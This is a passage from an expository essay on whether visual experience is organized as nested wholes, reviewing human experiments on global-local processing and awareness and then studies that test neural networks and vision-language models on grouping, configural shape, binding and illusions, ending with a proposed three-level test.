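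The results fitted the theory in three ways. People reported the tilt of the rectangle faster than the tilt of its lines. Recordings of the brain's magnetic fields contained information about the rectangle early in visual processing, whether or not the task required it. When people could report whatever they noticed, they mostly reported the rectangle's tilt. People who reported it more often and more quickly also did better when the task was to judge it, so these free reports seem reliable.

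This is better evidence about experience than most global–local experiments, because it includes what people noticed without being told which level to look for. It also separates the order of visual processing from the order of report, which tend to be hard to tell apart in reaction times to compound letters. The visual system must have used the lines to find the rectangle, yet people reported the rectangle first. But this doesn't show that the rectangle formed unconsciously. The textures were in plain view, and a brain signal that appears regardless of the task may still accompany awareness.

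Sabary and colleagues disagree with that second step of the theory. Their results with unseen primes suggested that the visual system had registered the stars but not yet combined them, so they argue that at least some integration does not happen unconsciously. Their results with seen primes fit the rest of the theory quite well, since a 40 ms glimpse produced priming from the large shape and none from the elements. If unseen large shapes do cause priming at longer intervals, as the 2023 study found, the second step could also be right.

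Even if Sabary and colleagues are right that the large shape and awareness go together, awareness may not produce the shape. *The function of conscious vision* raises the possibility that grouping accompanies consciousness only because it takes more time and more elaborate computation. The primes were physically the same on seen and unseen trials, but the brain may respond more strongly on some trials than on others. More extensive processing could have produced both a large shape and a report of seeing something, without either causing the other. Or forming a whole could bring a figure to awareness. Comparing trials by their ratings can't distinguish these possibilities.

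### Which step of the argument holds

The argument that experience is nested moves from the stimulus to how it is processed, and then from processing to experience. Behavioural evidence supports the first step. Masked priming strengthens that support, because rows of dots, squares made of corners and perhaps the elements of a compound figure can all affect people's responses when they report seeing nothing. But because this processing can occur without reported awareness, it weakens any direct inference from processing to experience. The global interference that Navon measured can also occur without reported awareness. *Visual perception without awareness in a patient with posterior cortical atrophy* (Filoteo, Friedrich and colleagues, 2002) describes a man with a degenerative brain disease who denied seeing the large letters at all, yet showed a normal pattern of interference from them when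 he named the small ones.

Sabary's conclusion that a large shape made of small ones forms only with awareness is not enough to support the inference for compound figures. If correct, it would make a sign of the large shape a sign of awareness, but the inference needs awareness of the large shape in particular. People rated whether they had seen any shape, small or large, so someone who glimpsed a single star could have given a rating of 2 or 3 while the diamond affected their response without their noticing it. The evidence that the large shape requires even general awareness is also moderate and disputed.

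None of these experiments tests whether the whole, seen or unseen, contains its parts. Sabary and colleagues measured priming from the diamond and from the stars in separate blocks, so their results don't show whether the visual system connected the two. An experimenter could adapt the test of level binding by hiding an H made of S's and checking whether it sped up responses to the same figure more than responses to an S made of H's. If it did, without making people faster at either letter alone, even level binding could occur without awareness, and correct behaviour in a binding task would no longer by itself be a sign of experience.

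Inferring experience from the percept therefore still requires either reports or a theory of which processing is conscious. Reports are more trustworthy when a figure stays in view and people can check their description against it than when it appears briefly between two masks.

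## The same tests given to artificial vision systems

Experimenters can read every number that many artificial vision systems compute while processing a picture, whereas they have to infer what happens inside a person from reports, reaction times and brain signals. These numbers can show which stage of processing separates one large shape from another, which is hard to establish in people. They don't reveal whether the system experiences anything.

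Most of these systems are neural networks, which are made of layers of simple units. Each unit combines the numbers it receives into one number, its activation, and passes it on to the next layer. The first layer receives the image, and the last produces the answer, such as a score for each kind of object. Training adjusts the connections between units to improve the answers. Many of the networks in these studies learned from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs of a thousand kinds of object.

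Researchers test artificial vision systems in two ways. One is to feed in two images, record one layer's activations for each, and calculate the distance between the two lists of numbers. A large distance means that the layer responds very differently to the two images. The other is to ask the system what an image shows and compare its answer with the truth or with what people say. Outsiders can usually use only the second method on commercial vision-language models (AI models that take images and text as input and answer in text), because the companies keep the models' internal workings private.

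### A global advantage in an untrained network

In *Qualitative similarities and differences in visual object representations*, Jacob, Pramod and colleagues (2021) tested object-recognition networks for known effects of human vision, including the global advantage. These networks do the same amount of computation for every picture, so they have no useful reaction times. The researchers therefore restated the advantage in terms of distance. People searching for one figure among copies of another find it faster the more different the two look, so the researchers used 1 divided by the search time as the distance between two figures in human perception.

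They made 49 compound figures by combining seven large shapes with the same seven small shapes. For each layer of a network, they calculated

global advantage index = (G − L) / (G + L)

where *G* is the average distance between figures that differ only in their large shape, and *L* is the average distance between figures that differ only in their small shapes. If *G* is 6 and *L* is 4, the index is 0.2. If the two are the other way round, it is −0.2. The index for people is positive.

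VGG-16, the network studied most closely, had a slightly positive global advantage index in its first layers and a clearly negative one in its later layers. Four other trained networks from the 2010s also lacked a global advantage at the stage that feeds into classification. But an untrained copy of VGG-16 with random connections had a clear global advantage, so learning to recognize objects had removed an advantage that the network's design alone produced.

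Jacob and colleagues speculate that training favours local detail because ImageNet contains many similar categories, including about 90 kinds of dog. Testing this would require training the same network on categories that differ more. They do not fully explain why the untrained network showed a global advantage. One possibility is that changing the large shape moves many of the small shapes, while changing the small shapes leaves them all in place.

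The untrained network showed a global advantage, but it could not recognize a square or anything else. In one of its late layers, the responses to different natural photographs were almost the same, with an average correlation of 0.98. A system can evidently have a global advantage without representing wholes in any useful sense. This strengthens the conclusion from human reaction times that the advantage is poor evidence of nesting. The lack of a global advantage in the trained networks is also only weak evidence that they don't represent wholes, since people who favour the small shapes can still use the large ones.

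Two other tests in the same study are more relevant to nesting. When people search for a broken object among intact copies, they find it harder to spot if the break falls between natural parts, apparently because the divided object still resembles the whole. VGG-16 showed this pattern in some of its middle layers but the opposite pattern in later ones, and none of the trained networks showed it in their final layers. The other test used faces with upside-down eyes and mouths, like those that Davidoff and colleagues showed to the Himba. A network trained to recognize faces distinguished normal from altered faces more strongly when the faces were upright, as people do. In VGG-16, which was trained on objects, this effect appeared in the middle layers and then vanished. A network's response to the features within a face therefore depends a good deal on what it was trained to do.

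Jacob and colleagues also tested VGG-16 on pictures of objects in matching and clashing settings, some of them from Davenport and Potter's experiment. A clashing setting lowered the network's accuracy by 27 percentage points, compared with 14 points for Davenport and Potter's participants. Jacob and colleagues think mismatched local features caused the network's drop, because it relied so heavily on local features in the other tests. If they are right, a setting can strongly affect object recognition even in a system that doesn't represent the setting as a whole.

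### Grouping at the last layers

The method also works for configural superiority, in which people tell two diagonals apart more easily when the same added lines turn them into an arrow and a triangle. In *Mixed Evidence for Gestalt Grouping in Deep Neural Networks*, Biscione and Bowers (2022) tested 16 networks, measuring the distance between each network's responses to two simple images before and after adding the same context to both. If the distance grew, the network had an equivalent of the human effect.

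The first experiment used two images that differed only in the position of a single dot. Adding a second dot, in the same place in both images, created a pair whose spacing or direction differed between the images. A third dot could make the dots line up in one image but not the other. People tell the images apart faster with each addition.

At the last layer, the results were quite similar to those of people. All the convolutional networks (which scan an image with small filters) trained on labelled photographs responded to spacing and alignment, and half of them also responded to direction. Spacing had the largest effect and direction the smallest, as in people. But in the middle layers, the extra dots made the two images harder to tell apart. The networks had detected the dots by then, since adding one to an empty background increased the distance in all 16, but they did not benefit from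 the relation between dots until the end.

This order makes the networks doubtful models of human vision. Psychologists widely assume that grouping organizes a scene so that people can recognize the objects in it, but in these networks grouping appeared only at the stage that classifies the object. Biscione and Bowers suggest that the type of layer may be responsible. Most convolutional networks have only one fully connected layer, the last, in which every unit connects to every unit of the layer before. AlexNet has several such layers, and grouping effects appeared in the earlier ones too.

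The networks were less like people when tested with line drawings from James Pomerantz's 1977 study. Of the five sets of drawings that help people most, three helped all the networks trained on labelled photographs, but the other two helped only a few. Almost every network also benefited from at least one of the sets that make people slower.

The results also depend on how distance is measured. Biscione and Bowers mainly used the straight-line distance between two lists of activations. When they used a measure that ignores the overall strength of the activations, the effects shrank and some reversed. Since nobody knows which measure best corresponds to how different two things look, the results are only moderate evidence of grouping.

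### Networks that fill in missing patches

Networks may do better when trained by masked autoencoding, which Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) studied in *From Local Cues to Global Percepts*. The network receives a photograph with some patches hidden and has to reconstruct them from the rest, which rewards it for using information from distant parts of the picture.

Li and colleagues showed one of these networks Kanizsa's figure and mapped its activations in colour. In some parts of the network, the illusory triangle stood out from the background when the missing wedges lined up, but not when they were misaligned. For a curve made of dots, the activations were similar for the dots and the gaps between them. These maps are suggestive, but they show only certain parts of the network and don't establish that it uses the triangle for anything.

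The researchers also devised a scored test. A program made two scrambled versions of a photograph, keeping its local textures but not its overall layout, and the task was to pick the odd one out of the three images. Thirty-two people did the same task with 800 ms of viewing time. In the 2025 results, most networks trained only to classify objects did worse than people, while some trained by masked autoencoding did better.

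Further training on classification lowered the scores, which fits Jacob's finding that learning to recognize objects favours local detail. But some of the information remained, since one network's score after this training rose from 69.8% to 94.6% when the researchers kept only the most active fifth of its units.

Li and colleagues describe the link between this test and Gestalt organization as a correlation and do not claim to show that one causes the other. A network could pass by detecting that only one of the three images has a layout, without representing any object in the photograph or which parts belong to it.

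### The same pieces in two arrangements

A stricter test changes only how a picture's elements are arranged. Doshi, Fel and colleagues did this in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025), with pictures that work like anagrams. They used an image generator to make 16 square pieces that form one animal, such as a wolf, in one arrangement and a different animal, such as an elephant, in another arrangement. Someone who looked only at the pieces could not tell which animal they were meant to form.

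The Configural Shape Score is the percentage of pairs in which a system classifies both animals correctly. There are nine possible animals, so random guessing would succeed on 1 in 81 pairs, or about 1.2%. A system that always labeled a certain set of pieces "wolf" would get one animal right in each such pair, but it would still score zero because both answers must be correct.

Doshi and colleagues tested 86 networks on 72 pairs. The highest scores came close to those of people who saw each picture for 750 ms, but networks with similar accuracy on ordinary photographs could score very differently:

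| Network (tested in 2025) | Accuracy on ImageNet | Configural Shape Score |
|---|---|---|
| SigLIP, trained to match images with captions | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| DINOv2, trained without labels | 84.1% | 61.1% |
| ViT-B/16, trained on labelled photographs | 76.4% | 23.6% |
| BagNet-33, limited to small regions | 61.3% | 5.5% |

The edges where two pieces meet differ between the arrangements, so a network could in principle identify the animal from these seams. BagNet is a useful control for this because each of its units responds to a region at most 33 pixels wide, which is enough to cover a seam but not the whole animal. Its score was close to chance. Doshi and colleagues also repeated the test with 1,440 pairs, and the new scores had a correlation of 0.99 with the old ones.

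The researchers then interfered with DINOv2, a transformer network that divides an image into patches and combines information between them, to find out how it used the arrangement. When they limited each patch to information from patches one or two steps away, the score fell sharply, especially when they did so in the middle layers. Blocking only the nearby patches hardly changed the score. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because it shows that the network's answers depended on relations across the image.

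Doshi and colleagues measured the distances between networks' internal representations of images with the same pieces but different animals, and of images of the same animal with different pieces. In the early layers of a high-scoring network, sharing pieces made the representations of two images more similar. Showing the same animal began to affect similarity past the midpoint, and sharing pieces had no effect by the last layers. In ResNet-50, which scored 16.7%, shared pieces affected similarity more than the animal did in every layer.

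High-scoring networks therefore pass the test of a holistic property, since the arrangement belongs to no single piece. It is less clear whether they also represent the parts. The network's final summary of the image seems to retain the elephant but not the pieces. That would be a whole without parts if the pieces were the elephant's parts, but they are arbitrary squares, and one might contain half an ear and some background. A nested representation of an elephant would include the ear rather than the square. The task only requires naming the animal, so it can't show whether the network represents the ear, and Doshi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test how objects are composed of parts.

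Their results also disagree with Li's about training. Doshi and colleagues found that learning to fill in patches was not enough for a high score and that DINOv2 was among the best networks, whereas Li and colleagues ranked DINOv2 well below networks trained by masked autoencoding. The tests may measure different abilities, since a network can detect that a picture has lost its layout without being able to recognize an animal from its layout. Either ranking alone would be a poor guide to which networks perceive wholes.

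### Right answers and human mistakes

Two systems can be equally accurate and still organize pictures differently, so mistakes can be more informative than accuracy. In *More Accurate, Less Human* (August 2026), Athreya and Malladi compared 45 models with people on four tasks. Fifteen were networks that turn images into lists of numbers, and the other 30 answered in text.

The most informative task used 80 black silhouettes of things such as bears, bicycles and knives. The models had to choose one of 16 names for each silhouette, as ten people had done in an earlier study. The people were right 71.9% of the time on average, and 34 of the 45 models did better.

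To find out whether the models also had trouble with the same silhouettes as people, Athreya and Malladi calculated error consistency:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Here, two observers agree on an image if both identify it correctly or both get it wrong. If seven of the ten people misidentified a silhouette, a model that also got it wrong would agree with 70% of them on that image. The expected agreement is how often two unrelated observers would agree, given only their accuracy.

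For example, Claude Opus 4.6 was right on 77.5% of the silhouettes, and people were right on 71.9%. If the model's errors were unrelated to people's, both would be right 55.7% of the time (0.775 × 0.719) and both wrong 6.3% of the time (0.225 × 0.281), so they would agree 62.0% of the time. The published κ of about 0.59 implies that they actually agreed about 84.4% of the time, since (0.844 − 0.620) / (1 − 0.620) ≈ 0.59. κ would be 0 if the model's errors were unrelated to people's and 1 if the two agreed perfectly.

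People do not agree perfectly with one another either. The average κ between two of the ten people was 0.489, and individual pairs ranged from 0.150 to 0.812. Four models were both more accurate than people and at least this consistent with them:

| | Accuracy (August 2026) | κ |
|---|---|---|
| Average person | 71.9% | 0.489 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.5% | 0.589 |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.5% | 0.536 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.2% | 0.510 |
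| GPT-5.4 Pro | 85.1% | 0.493 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.7% | 0.389 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.8% | 0.372 |

Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.8 had almost the same accuracy, but the newer model's errors were much less like people's. The other 30 models that were more accurate than people also fell short on consistency. The estimates are imprecise because they are based on only 80 images, and Athreya and Malladi describe the best results as matching people rather than surpassing them.

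The remaining tasks were to pick the odd colour out of three, pick the odd object out of three, and count the colours in a scatterplot. Models that did well on one task often did poorly on another, and the correlations between the rankings ranged from 0.15 to 0.62. People's results are similarly inconsistent across tests of global and local processing, so none of these scores is a reliable measure of how well a model perceives wholes in general.

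Of the four tasks that Athreya and Malladi describe as tests of Gestalt grouping, only the scatterplot seems to require grouping scattered elements, and there the models' accuracy didn't decline between 6 and 12 colours, where people start to have trouble. The silhouettes are solid black shapes, so recognizing one means identifying an outline, not closing a gap in it. Choosing the odd colour or object requires judging how similar things are when they are already separate. The consistency scores are good evidence that a few models find the same outlines difficult as people do, but each outline is a single whole, and nobody asked the models about its parts.

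### Conflicting cues

Global interference is harder to compare, because a model that answers in text has no obvious reaction time, but interference can instead lower its accuracy. *Increasing Computation Resolves Conflicts in Vision Language Models* (May 2025) reports an average accuracy of 85.2% when an image and its accompanying text agreed and 56.7% when they conflicted. Tasks modelled on the flanker test, in which irrelevant items next to a target suggest the wrong answer, showed some of the largest drops.

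*Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models* (Teker, Xiao and colleagues, October 2026) applied the Stroop test to CLIP, a network that matches images with captions. In this test, a word such as "red" appears in blue ink and the task is to name the ink colour. People are slower and make more mistakes when the word and the ink colour differ. CLIP chose the right ink colour for only about 20% of the conflicting images, although it identified the word in 97.8% of them. When the researchers scrambled the letters so that they no longer spelled a colour, CLIP chose the right ink colour about 78% of the time.

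The wording of the question greatly affected the accuracy of models that answer in text. Qwen2-VL named the ink color correctly 60% of the time after a short question, but 31% of the time after a longer one that told it to ignore the word. With other wordings, its accuracy ranged from 24% to 97%. These were older, openly available models, so the figures don't describe the strongest systems of late 2026. But a single score can depend as much on the wording of the question as on how the model processes the image.

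Interference between a word and its ink color is no better evidence of nested wholes in models than it is in people, because a word and its color are not related as whole and part.

Recognising a familiar whole can also make its parts harder to detect. In *Cognitive Mismatch in Multimodal Large Language Models for Discrete Symbol Understanding*, Li, Kuang and colleagues (2026) gave vision-language models handwritten Chinese characters, some of them malformed. In results from March 2026, most models did very poorly at finding the malformed characters and often replaced them with the nearest real ones. A system that represented a character as an arrangement of strokes should be able to report a missing stroke. But the models may have registered the missing stroke and lost that information when producing text, because their training strongly favours real words.

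### Moving a whole and moving a part

Berman and Deng (2025), in *VLMs have Tunnel Vision*, tested whether models could combine information from different places in an image. In one task, the first image showed an object made of two to six simple shapes. In the second image, the whole object had moved or turned, and in half the cases one shape had also shifted relative to the others. The model had to decide whether it was still the same object, which required distinguishing a change to the whole from a change to a part.

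The human evaluator got every answer right, but none of the models tested in 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o4-mini, did significantly better than the 50% expected from guessing. Those three improved by 12 to 17 percentage points when the shapes no longer touched, or when the whole object stayed in place. Connecting elements helps people see them as one thing, but it seems to have made the parts harder for these models to compare.

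This is some of the clearest evidence against nested wholes in an artificial system, because the models failed at the relation itself, not only at recognizing shapes. It covers only models from 2025, and several generations have followed. The human baseline also came from the researchers' own evaluation, but the task is easy enough that this probably makes little difference.

Another task was a scavenger hunt. Each shape in a grid carried a label naming the next shape to find, and the model had to follow two to four labels and give the colour of the last shape. Only o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro did clearly better than the roughly 9% expected from guessing, while the human evaluator again made no mistakes. About 30% of the labels named shapes that weren't in the grid, so a model that made a mistake often reached a label it couldn't follow, but Berman and Deng found no sign that the models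 used these labels to correct themselves. The task requires linking one place to the next, but the places need not form a whole, so failing it is weaker evidence about nesting than failing the first task.

### Reasoning tokens in place of reaction times

Many recent models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and they can use more tokens (words or pieces of words) for some questions than for others. In *Do vision-language models search like humans?* (June 2026), Wick used the number of reasoning tokens as a stand-in for reaction time.

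The easiest task was to detect whether there was a red T among black T's. In a harder task, the red T was among red L's and black T's, so neither colour nor shape alone was enough to find it. As the number of letters grows, people take longer on the harder search but not on the easiest one. GPT-5.5 followed the same pattern in its token use. When the target was present, it used about 5 more tokens for each extra letter in the harder search, and at most half a token more in the easiest one. Across 16 combinations of task, number of letters and presence of the target, its average token count correlated with people's average reaction time at 0.73.

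People need about 2.8 times as much extra time per letter when the target is absent as when it is present, presumably because they have to check more of the display. GPT-5.5 showed the reverse pattern in the same search, using 5.0 extra tokens per letter when the target was present and 2.9 when it was absent. Wick suggests that the models may use the additional tokens to confirm a target they have found. But when GPT-5.5 searched for a black T among black L's, it followed the human pattern, using 12.5 extra tokens per letter when the T was absent and 3.8 when it was present.

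That last search is the most relevant to wholes, because a T and an L contain the same two strokes and differ only in how they are arranged. GPT-5.5 was at least 96% accurate even with 32 letters. Claude Opus 4.8 made no mistakes and used three or four tokens however many letters there were. Both models could therefore use the arrangement of the strokes, but the token counts show that only GPT-5.5 searched, and that it searched slowly.

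Token counts fail as a measure of difficulty in such cases because some models adjust how much they reason. A low count may mean that the task was easy, or that the model answered without writing out its reasoning. Accuracy can then show difficulty that the token count doesn't. When Claude Opus 4.8 had to confirm that there was no tilted bar among vertical ones, it hardly reasoned and was right on 51 of 100 trials. GPT-5.5 was right on all 100, but used more than three times as many tokens as in the reverse task.

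Researchers could count a model's reasoning tokens to look for global advantage and interference in compound figures, but the results would be even harder to interpret than human reaction times. A model typically converts the image into numbers before it writes its first reasoning token, so the count measures work done after that and can't show which level of the figure the model registered first. The count would be closer to a measure of the decisions and responses that Jeff Miller thought gave the large letter its advantage in people.

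### Testing containment in a machine

Most of these experiments test one level of grouping, in which dots form a pair, pieces form an animal, or an outline forms a bear. Jacob's compound figures have two levels. None of the experiments used a figure with a middle level that the system would have to treat as both a whole and a part.

Distances between a network's responses to different images are particularly weak evidence that it represents containment. Jacob's 49 figures include 21 pairs in which two shapes trade places, such as a square made of circles and a circle made of squares. Responding differently to the two images would not show that a network binds each shape to its level, because the images differ in almost every detail and even their raw pixels would distinguish them.

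A better method would be to train a simple program to read the large shape and the small shape from the network's activations, then test it on combinations left out of its training. If it succeeded, the activations would contain information about which shape was at which level. The researchers would then need to add displays of a large square next to a cluster of small circles, and check whether the program could also read from the activations that the circles did not make up the square. Even this would show only that the activations contain the information. To find out whether the network uses that information, the researchers would have to disrupt it and see whether the network's answers change, as Doshi and colleagues did with DINOv2.

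Researchers can ask a vision-language model what the large shape is made of. But its training text and images probably include many descriptions of an H made of S's, so a correct answer might be memorized. Unfamiliar shapes would make this less likely, and a third level would let researchers ask about the same shape as a whole and as a part. Recording the model's mistakes could also help distinguish failures of binding from failures of recognition, as it did in Hübner and Volberg's experiments.

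## Which findings a machine would have to reproduce

A machine could reproduce many findings about human perception without having nested wholes. It could also have them and still perceive quite differently from a person. To decide which findings matter, we can ask of each one whether a system with nested wholes would have to show it, whether a system without them could also show it, and whether it bears on experience or only on processing.

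For this purpose, a machine has nested wholes if its model of the world is organized into them, whether or not it experiences anything. Evidence about experience has to come from people. *Representational markers of consciousness* describes one common standard, the facilitation hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a response is a marker of consciousness if, in healthy people, consciously perceiving a stimulus causes or helps the response more than unconsciously processing it does.

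| Finding in people | Must a system with nested wholes show it? | Could a system without them show it? | Does it bear on experience? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grouping | Yes, but not by human rules | Yes | Weakly |
| Global advantage | No | Yes | Hardly |
| Global interference | No | Yes | Hardly |
| Parts that depend on the whole | Yes, in some form | Yes, with a single level of parts | Somewhat |
| Level binding | Yes | Yes, by labelling each shape with its size | Unknown |
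| A middle level that is both whole and part | Yes | Unlikely, if the test requires both roles at once | Unknown |
| Effects of scene context | No | Yes, through association | Hardly |
| Link with awareness | No | Yes | Yes, but it relies on reports |

### Findings that prove little about nesting

To see separate pieces as one large shape, a system has to group them somehow, but not necessarily as humans do. A system that always grouped dots by colour before distance would break the distance law for dot lattices, but it could still build groups out of groups. Grouping alone isn't enough for nesting, because it can stop at a single layer. It is also only weak evidence about experience, since even masked rows of dots can affect responses.

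Global advantage is mainly evidence about the order in which a system processes or uses information. It is neither necessary nor sufficient for experience to be made of nested wholes. Some students lacked it without any sign that they saw fewer levels, and an untrained network that could not recognize anything had it.

Interference doesn't require a whole and its parts. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which seven AI models were given a line drawing of a cat with the word "DOG" on top of it and asked to name the animal. Six answered "dog" on all 50 trials, in English and in Chinese. For those six, the word overrode the drawing, although the cat wasn't made of the word. A system with nested wholes might also show no interference if it were good enough at ignoring one level. A man who denied seeing large letters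 still showed interference from them, so the effect is poor evidence of experience.

Recognizing an object more easily in its usual scene requires knowledge of such scenes. A system that had never encountered a kitchen would not recognize a pot more easily in one, even if it saw the pot, its lid and the lid's handle as nested wholes. Merely associating pots with stoves, however, would be enough for a system to show the effect without representing either as part of anything.

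The link with awareness is the only finding in the table that directly concerns experience, but it doesn't concern nesting. Grouping shapes into a large diamond could depend on awareness even if the diamond had only one level of parts, and a machine's world model could be nested without any awareness. The experiments also depend on people saying whether they saw the prime. A machine could answer the same question, but nobody has established that its answers track awareness.

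### Whether human timing and bias are required

Reaction times can reveal how a system is organized, so they may be relevant to machines as well as brains. In Yeari and Goldsmith's experiment, an extra level of rectangles slowed people down. If a machine slowed down similarly with each extra level, we would have some reason to suspect that it moved through a hierarchy.

We could conclude much less from the absence of such a delay. *Modern GLOM* (2026) describes a network that predicts all five levels of a hierarchy of face parts in one pass, then refines them by repeatedly passing information up and down the hierarchy. If this network has nested wholes, it has them without first perceiving the face and then working down to the eye. A network that does the same computation for every image also can't take longer when there are more levels.

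Working in steps may still help a system match features to the right objects. Haputhanthri and Campbell (2026), in *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, studied vision-language models that refer to objects by their coordinates, one at a time. Fine-tuning models to do this on new tasks eliminated binding errors, such as giving one object's colour to another. So a machine may need a sequence of steps to bind many features correctly, as people are thought to. That is a reason to let it work in steps during a test, but not to require that the steps take as long as a person's or start with the large shape.

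There is even less reason to require a machine to be biased in a particular direction. Some people favour small shapes and others large ones, and the same person can switch when a figure gets bigger. Many people would fail such a requirement, so it can't be a condition for having nested wholes.

### The three strongest candidates

That leaves level binding, parts that depend on the whole, and a middle level with both roles. Metzinger gives some independent support for choosing these three. He says that the features, objects and wider aspects of a conscious scene all influence one another. He also says that the brain has to combine them without "misassociations", while preserving the differences among the lower-level contents, at several levels of detail. These are descriptions of experience and proposals about the brain rather than experimental results, but they match the three candidates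 quite closely.

None of the three is enough alone. A computer's folders can contain other folders that contain files, and the computer always records correctly which is inside which. But a file doesn't change when someone moves it to another folder. Folders are sets within sets, which Metzinger would not accept as wholes, so a test also has to show that the parts depend on the whole.

Kanizsa's figure meets that condition, since the triangle makes the notched disks look complete, but it has no third level. A machine could pass an ordinary test of level binding with just two separate labels, "H, large" and "S, small".

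Parts can also depend too much on the whole. In the last layers of the network that recognized animals made of rearranged pieces, the animal mattered but the pieces no longer did. A system that represented only the whole would have no nesting. We don't know how much influence in each direction is enough, so this is the least precise of the three candidates. Three-level structure is the most important because it comes closest to the definition of nesting, but only if the test rules out three separate labels.

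### A test with three levels

Researchers have used most of the necessary methods separately. A procedure that combined them could go as follows:

1. Draw four unfamiliar shapes and give each a made-up name. Check that the system recognizes every shape alone, at every size in the test.
2. Build large shapes out of medium ones and medium shapes out of small ones, using all 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 combinations. The shape at one level then gives no clue to the shapes at the others.
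3. Draw the whole set at two scales, so that the medium shapes in the bigger figures are as large as the large shapes in the smaller figures. Absolute size then doesn't reveal the level.
4. Draw each small shape as a dark line with light edges that average out to the grey of the background. Blurring then removes the entire figure, so the system can't find the large shape from low spatial frequencies alone.
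5. Break the links between levels separately. For example, put a solid large outline next to a scattering of medium shapes that are still made of small ones. Ask which shapes make up which.
6. Ask a question whose answer depends on both roles of a medium shape.
7. Test whether the system distinguishes two similar medium shapes better or worse inside the large shape than among the same elements in a scrambled arrangement. Keep the nearest neighbours in place, so that they can't explain the difference.
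8. Repeat the test with shapes and arrangements from a new drawing program, in case the system has learned shortcuts for the old ones.

The first step prevents poor vision from being mistaken for a lack of structure. The other steps are still needed, because some of the models that Berman and Deng tested had done well on earlier tests of simple vision but failed to compare arrangements.

A system that labels shapes by their relative size would fail the fifth step. It could name the large, medium and small shapes in every ordinary figure, but it would give the same answer when the medium shapes lay beside the large one. Each of the two links can be intact or broken, which makes four possible displays, so guessing would be right a quarter of the time.

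For the sixth step, suppose a medium shape forms the left end of a large one, and a marked small element is at the top of the medium shape. The experimenter says that the entire figure makes a quarter turn clockwise, then the medium shape makes a half turn about its own centre. The first turn takes the medium shape to the top of the figure and the marked element to the medium shape's right side. The second takes the element to its left side. A system that applied only the first turn would answer "right", and one that applied only the second would answer "bottom". To answer correctly, a system must treat the medium shape both as a part that moves with the large shape and as a whole whose elements move with it. Describing the turns in words, instead of showing them, prevents the system from just following the marked element.

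In 24 of the 64 figures, all three shapes are different, so a system's mistakes can show which levels it confuses. A system that identified the shapes but guessed their levels would put them in the right order a sixth of the time. It would swap two neighbouring levels twice as often as it swapped the large and small shapes, since there are two neighbouring pairs. If all three sizes were equally easy to tell apart, a much higher share of neighbouring swaps than this would point to a stored chain of levels, as it would in people.

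### Controls for learned answers

Familiar figures are a poor choice for this test because AI models have often been trained on descriptions of them. In *The Illusion-Illusion*, Ullman (2024) showed vision-language models pictures that resembled well-known illusions but weren't illusions, such as lines that looked crooked and really were. Many of the models still treated them as illusions.

Models can also give correct answers from memory. In *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) tested models on classic illusions, such as two circles that look different in size but are the same, and on versions altered so that the right answer changed. They asked each question in two opposite forms and counted a model as correct only if it got both right. GPT-5 was correct for 91.7% of the original pictures but 4.5% of the altered ones.

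Altering a picture can make any question harder, so Sun and colleagues made matching pictures without the elements that cause the illusion. GPT-5's accuracy on these fell from 96.6% to 52.2%. They compared the two drops:

illusion multiplier = drop with the illusion / drop without it = 87.3 / 44.3 ≈ 1.97

The drop was about twice as large when the picture looked like a famous illusion, which suggests that the model's memory of the illusion overrode much of the visual information it could extract from the picture. Other models failed for different reasons, and some Qwen models, for instance, seemed to have trouble with visual processing.

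Newer models still have this problem with at least some figures. Watanabe (2026), in *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, made 300 new drawings of 25 illusions and tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5. Each illusion had a version with the misleading elements reversed and a control version without them. The simplest useful score for a yes-or-no question is

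stimulus effect = rate of illusion answers for the illusion − rate of illusion answers for the control

In the control for Kanizsa's triangle, the wedges missing from the discs faced outward, so the figure shouldn't look like a triangle. The models reported a triangle in 90% to 100% of these controls. With reasoning turned on and a neutral question, Sonnet had a stimulus effect of −0.45, meaning it reported the triangle less often when the illusion was present than in the control. Its "yes" to Kanizsa's figure is therefore not evidence of an illusory whole.

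But not every answer was a memory. The two lines of the Müller-Lyer illusion are equally long, but the fins at their ends make one look longer. Whenever Sonnet chose a line, it chose the one the fins made look longer, even after Watanabe reversed the fins. The same design would work for nested figures, where experimenters should count an answer such as "made of" only to the extent that it disappears when they remove the composition.

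### Three imagined systems

A network fails the first step if it responds more strongly to changes in a large shape than to changes in small ones but can't recognize either. Naming might be an unfair requirement, so the experimenters could let the network match shapes instead, or train a simple program to identify them from its activations. If the program also failed on new combinations, there would be no evidence that the network represented any shapes, nested or otherwise, and its global advantage would not count in its favour.

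A hypothetical vision-language model might name both shapes in 96 of 100 two-level figures but put them at the right levels in only 49 of those 96, where guessing would give 48. With three levels, it might name all the shapes in 90 figures and get the order right in 16, where guessing would give 15. Such a model would recognize shapes very well but fail to report their levels. People make similar mistakes with brief, masked figures, but this model would have the complete image throughout. *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* (2026) lists part–whole binding as a separate kind of failure from reporting an absent object or putting an object in the wrong place, a distinction that a single accuracy score would hide.

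The model might still have the missing information inside it. *The LLM Bottleneck* (2025) found that models' internal representations of images contained a lot of information about which categories belong to which broader ones, but the part that produces language failed to use it. The paper studied categories rather than parts and wholes, but information about levels could be lost in the same way.

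*Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) offers a way to check. Researchers train one program to read from a model's activations which features are present, and another to read which objects are present, meaning which features go together. They then estimate how much uncertainty remains about each:

H(F | Z) = uncertainty about the features, given the activations

H(O | Z) = uncertainty about the objects, given the activations

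We could treat "large H" and "small S" as objects, and the letters and sizes as features. If the activations revealed every feature but nothing about the pairing, the first number would be zero. The second would be 1 bit for two levels, which have two equally likely pairings, and log₂ 6 ≈ 2.6 bits for three, which have six. If both numbers were near zero, the information about levels would be in the activations but missing from the model's answers. I would then be wrong to say that the model couldn't bind shapes to levels, but its answers still wouldn't be evidence that it could use the binding.

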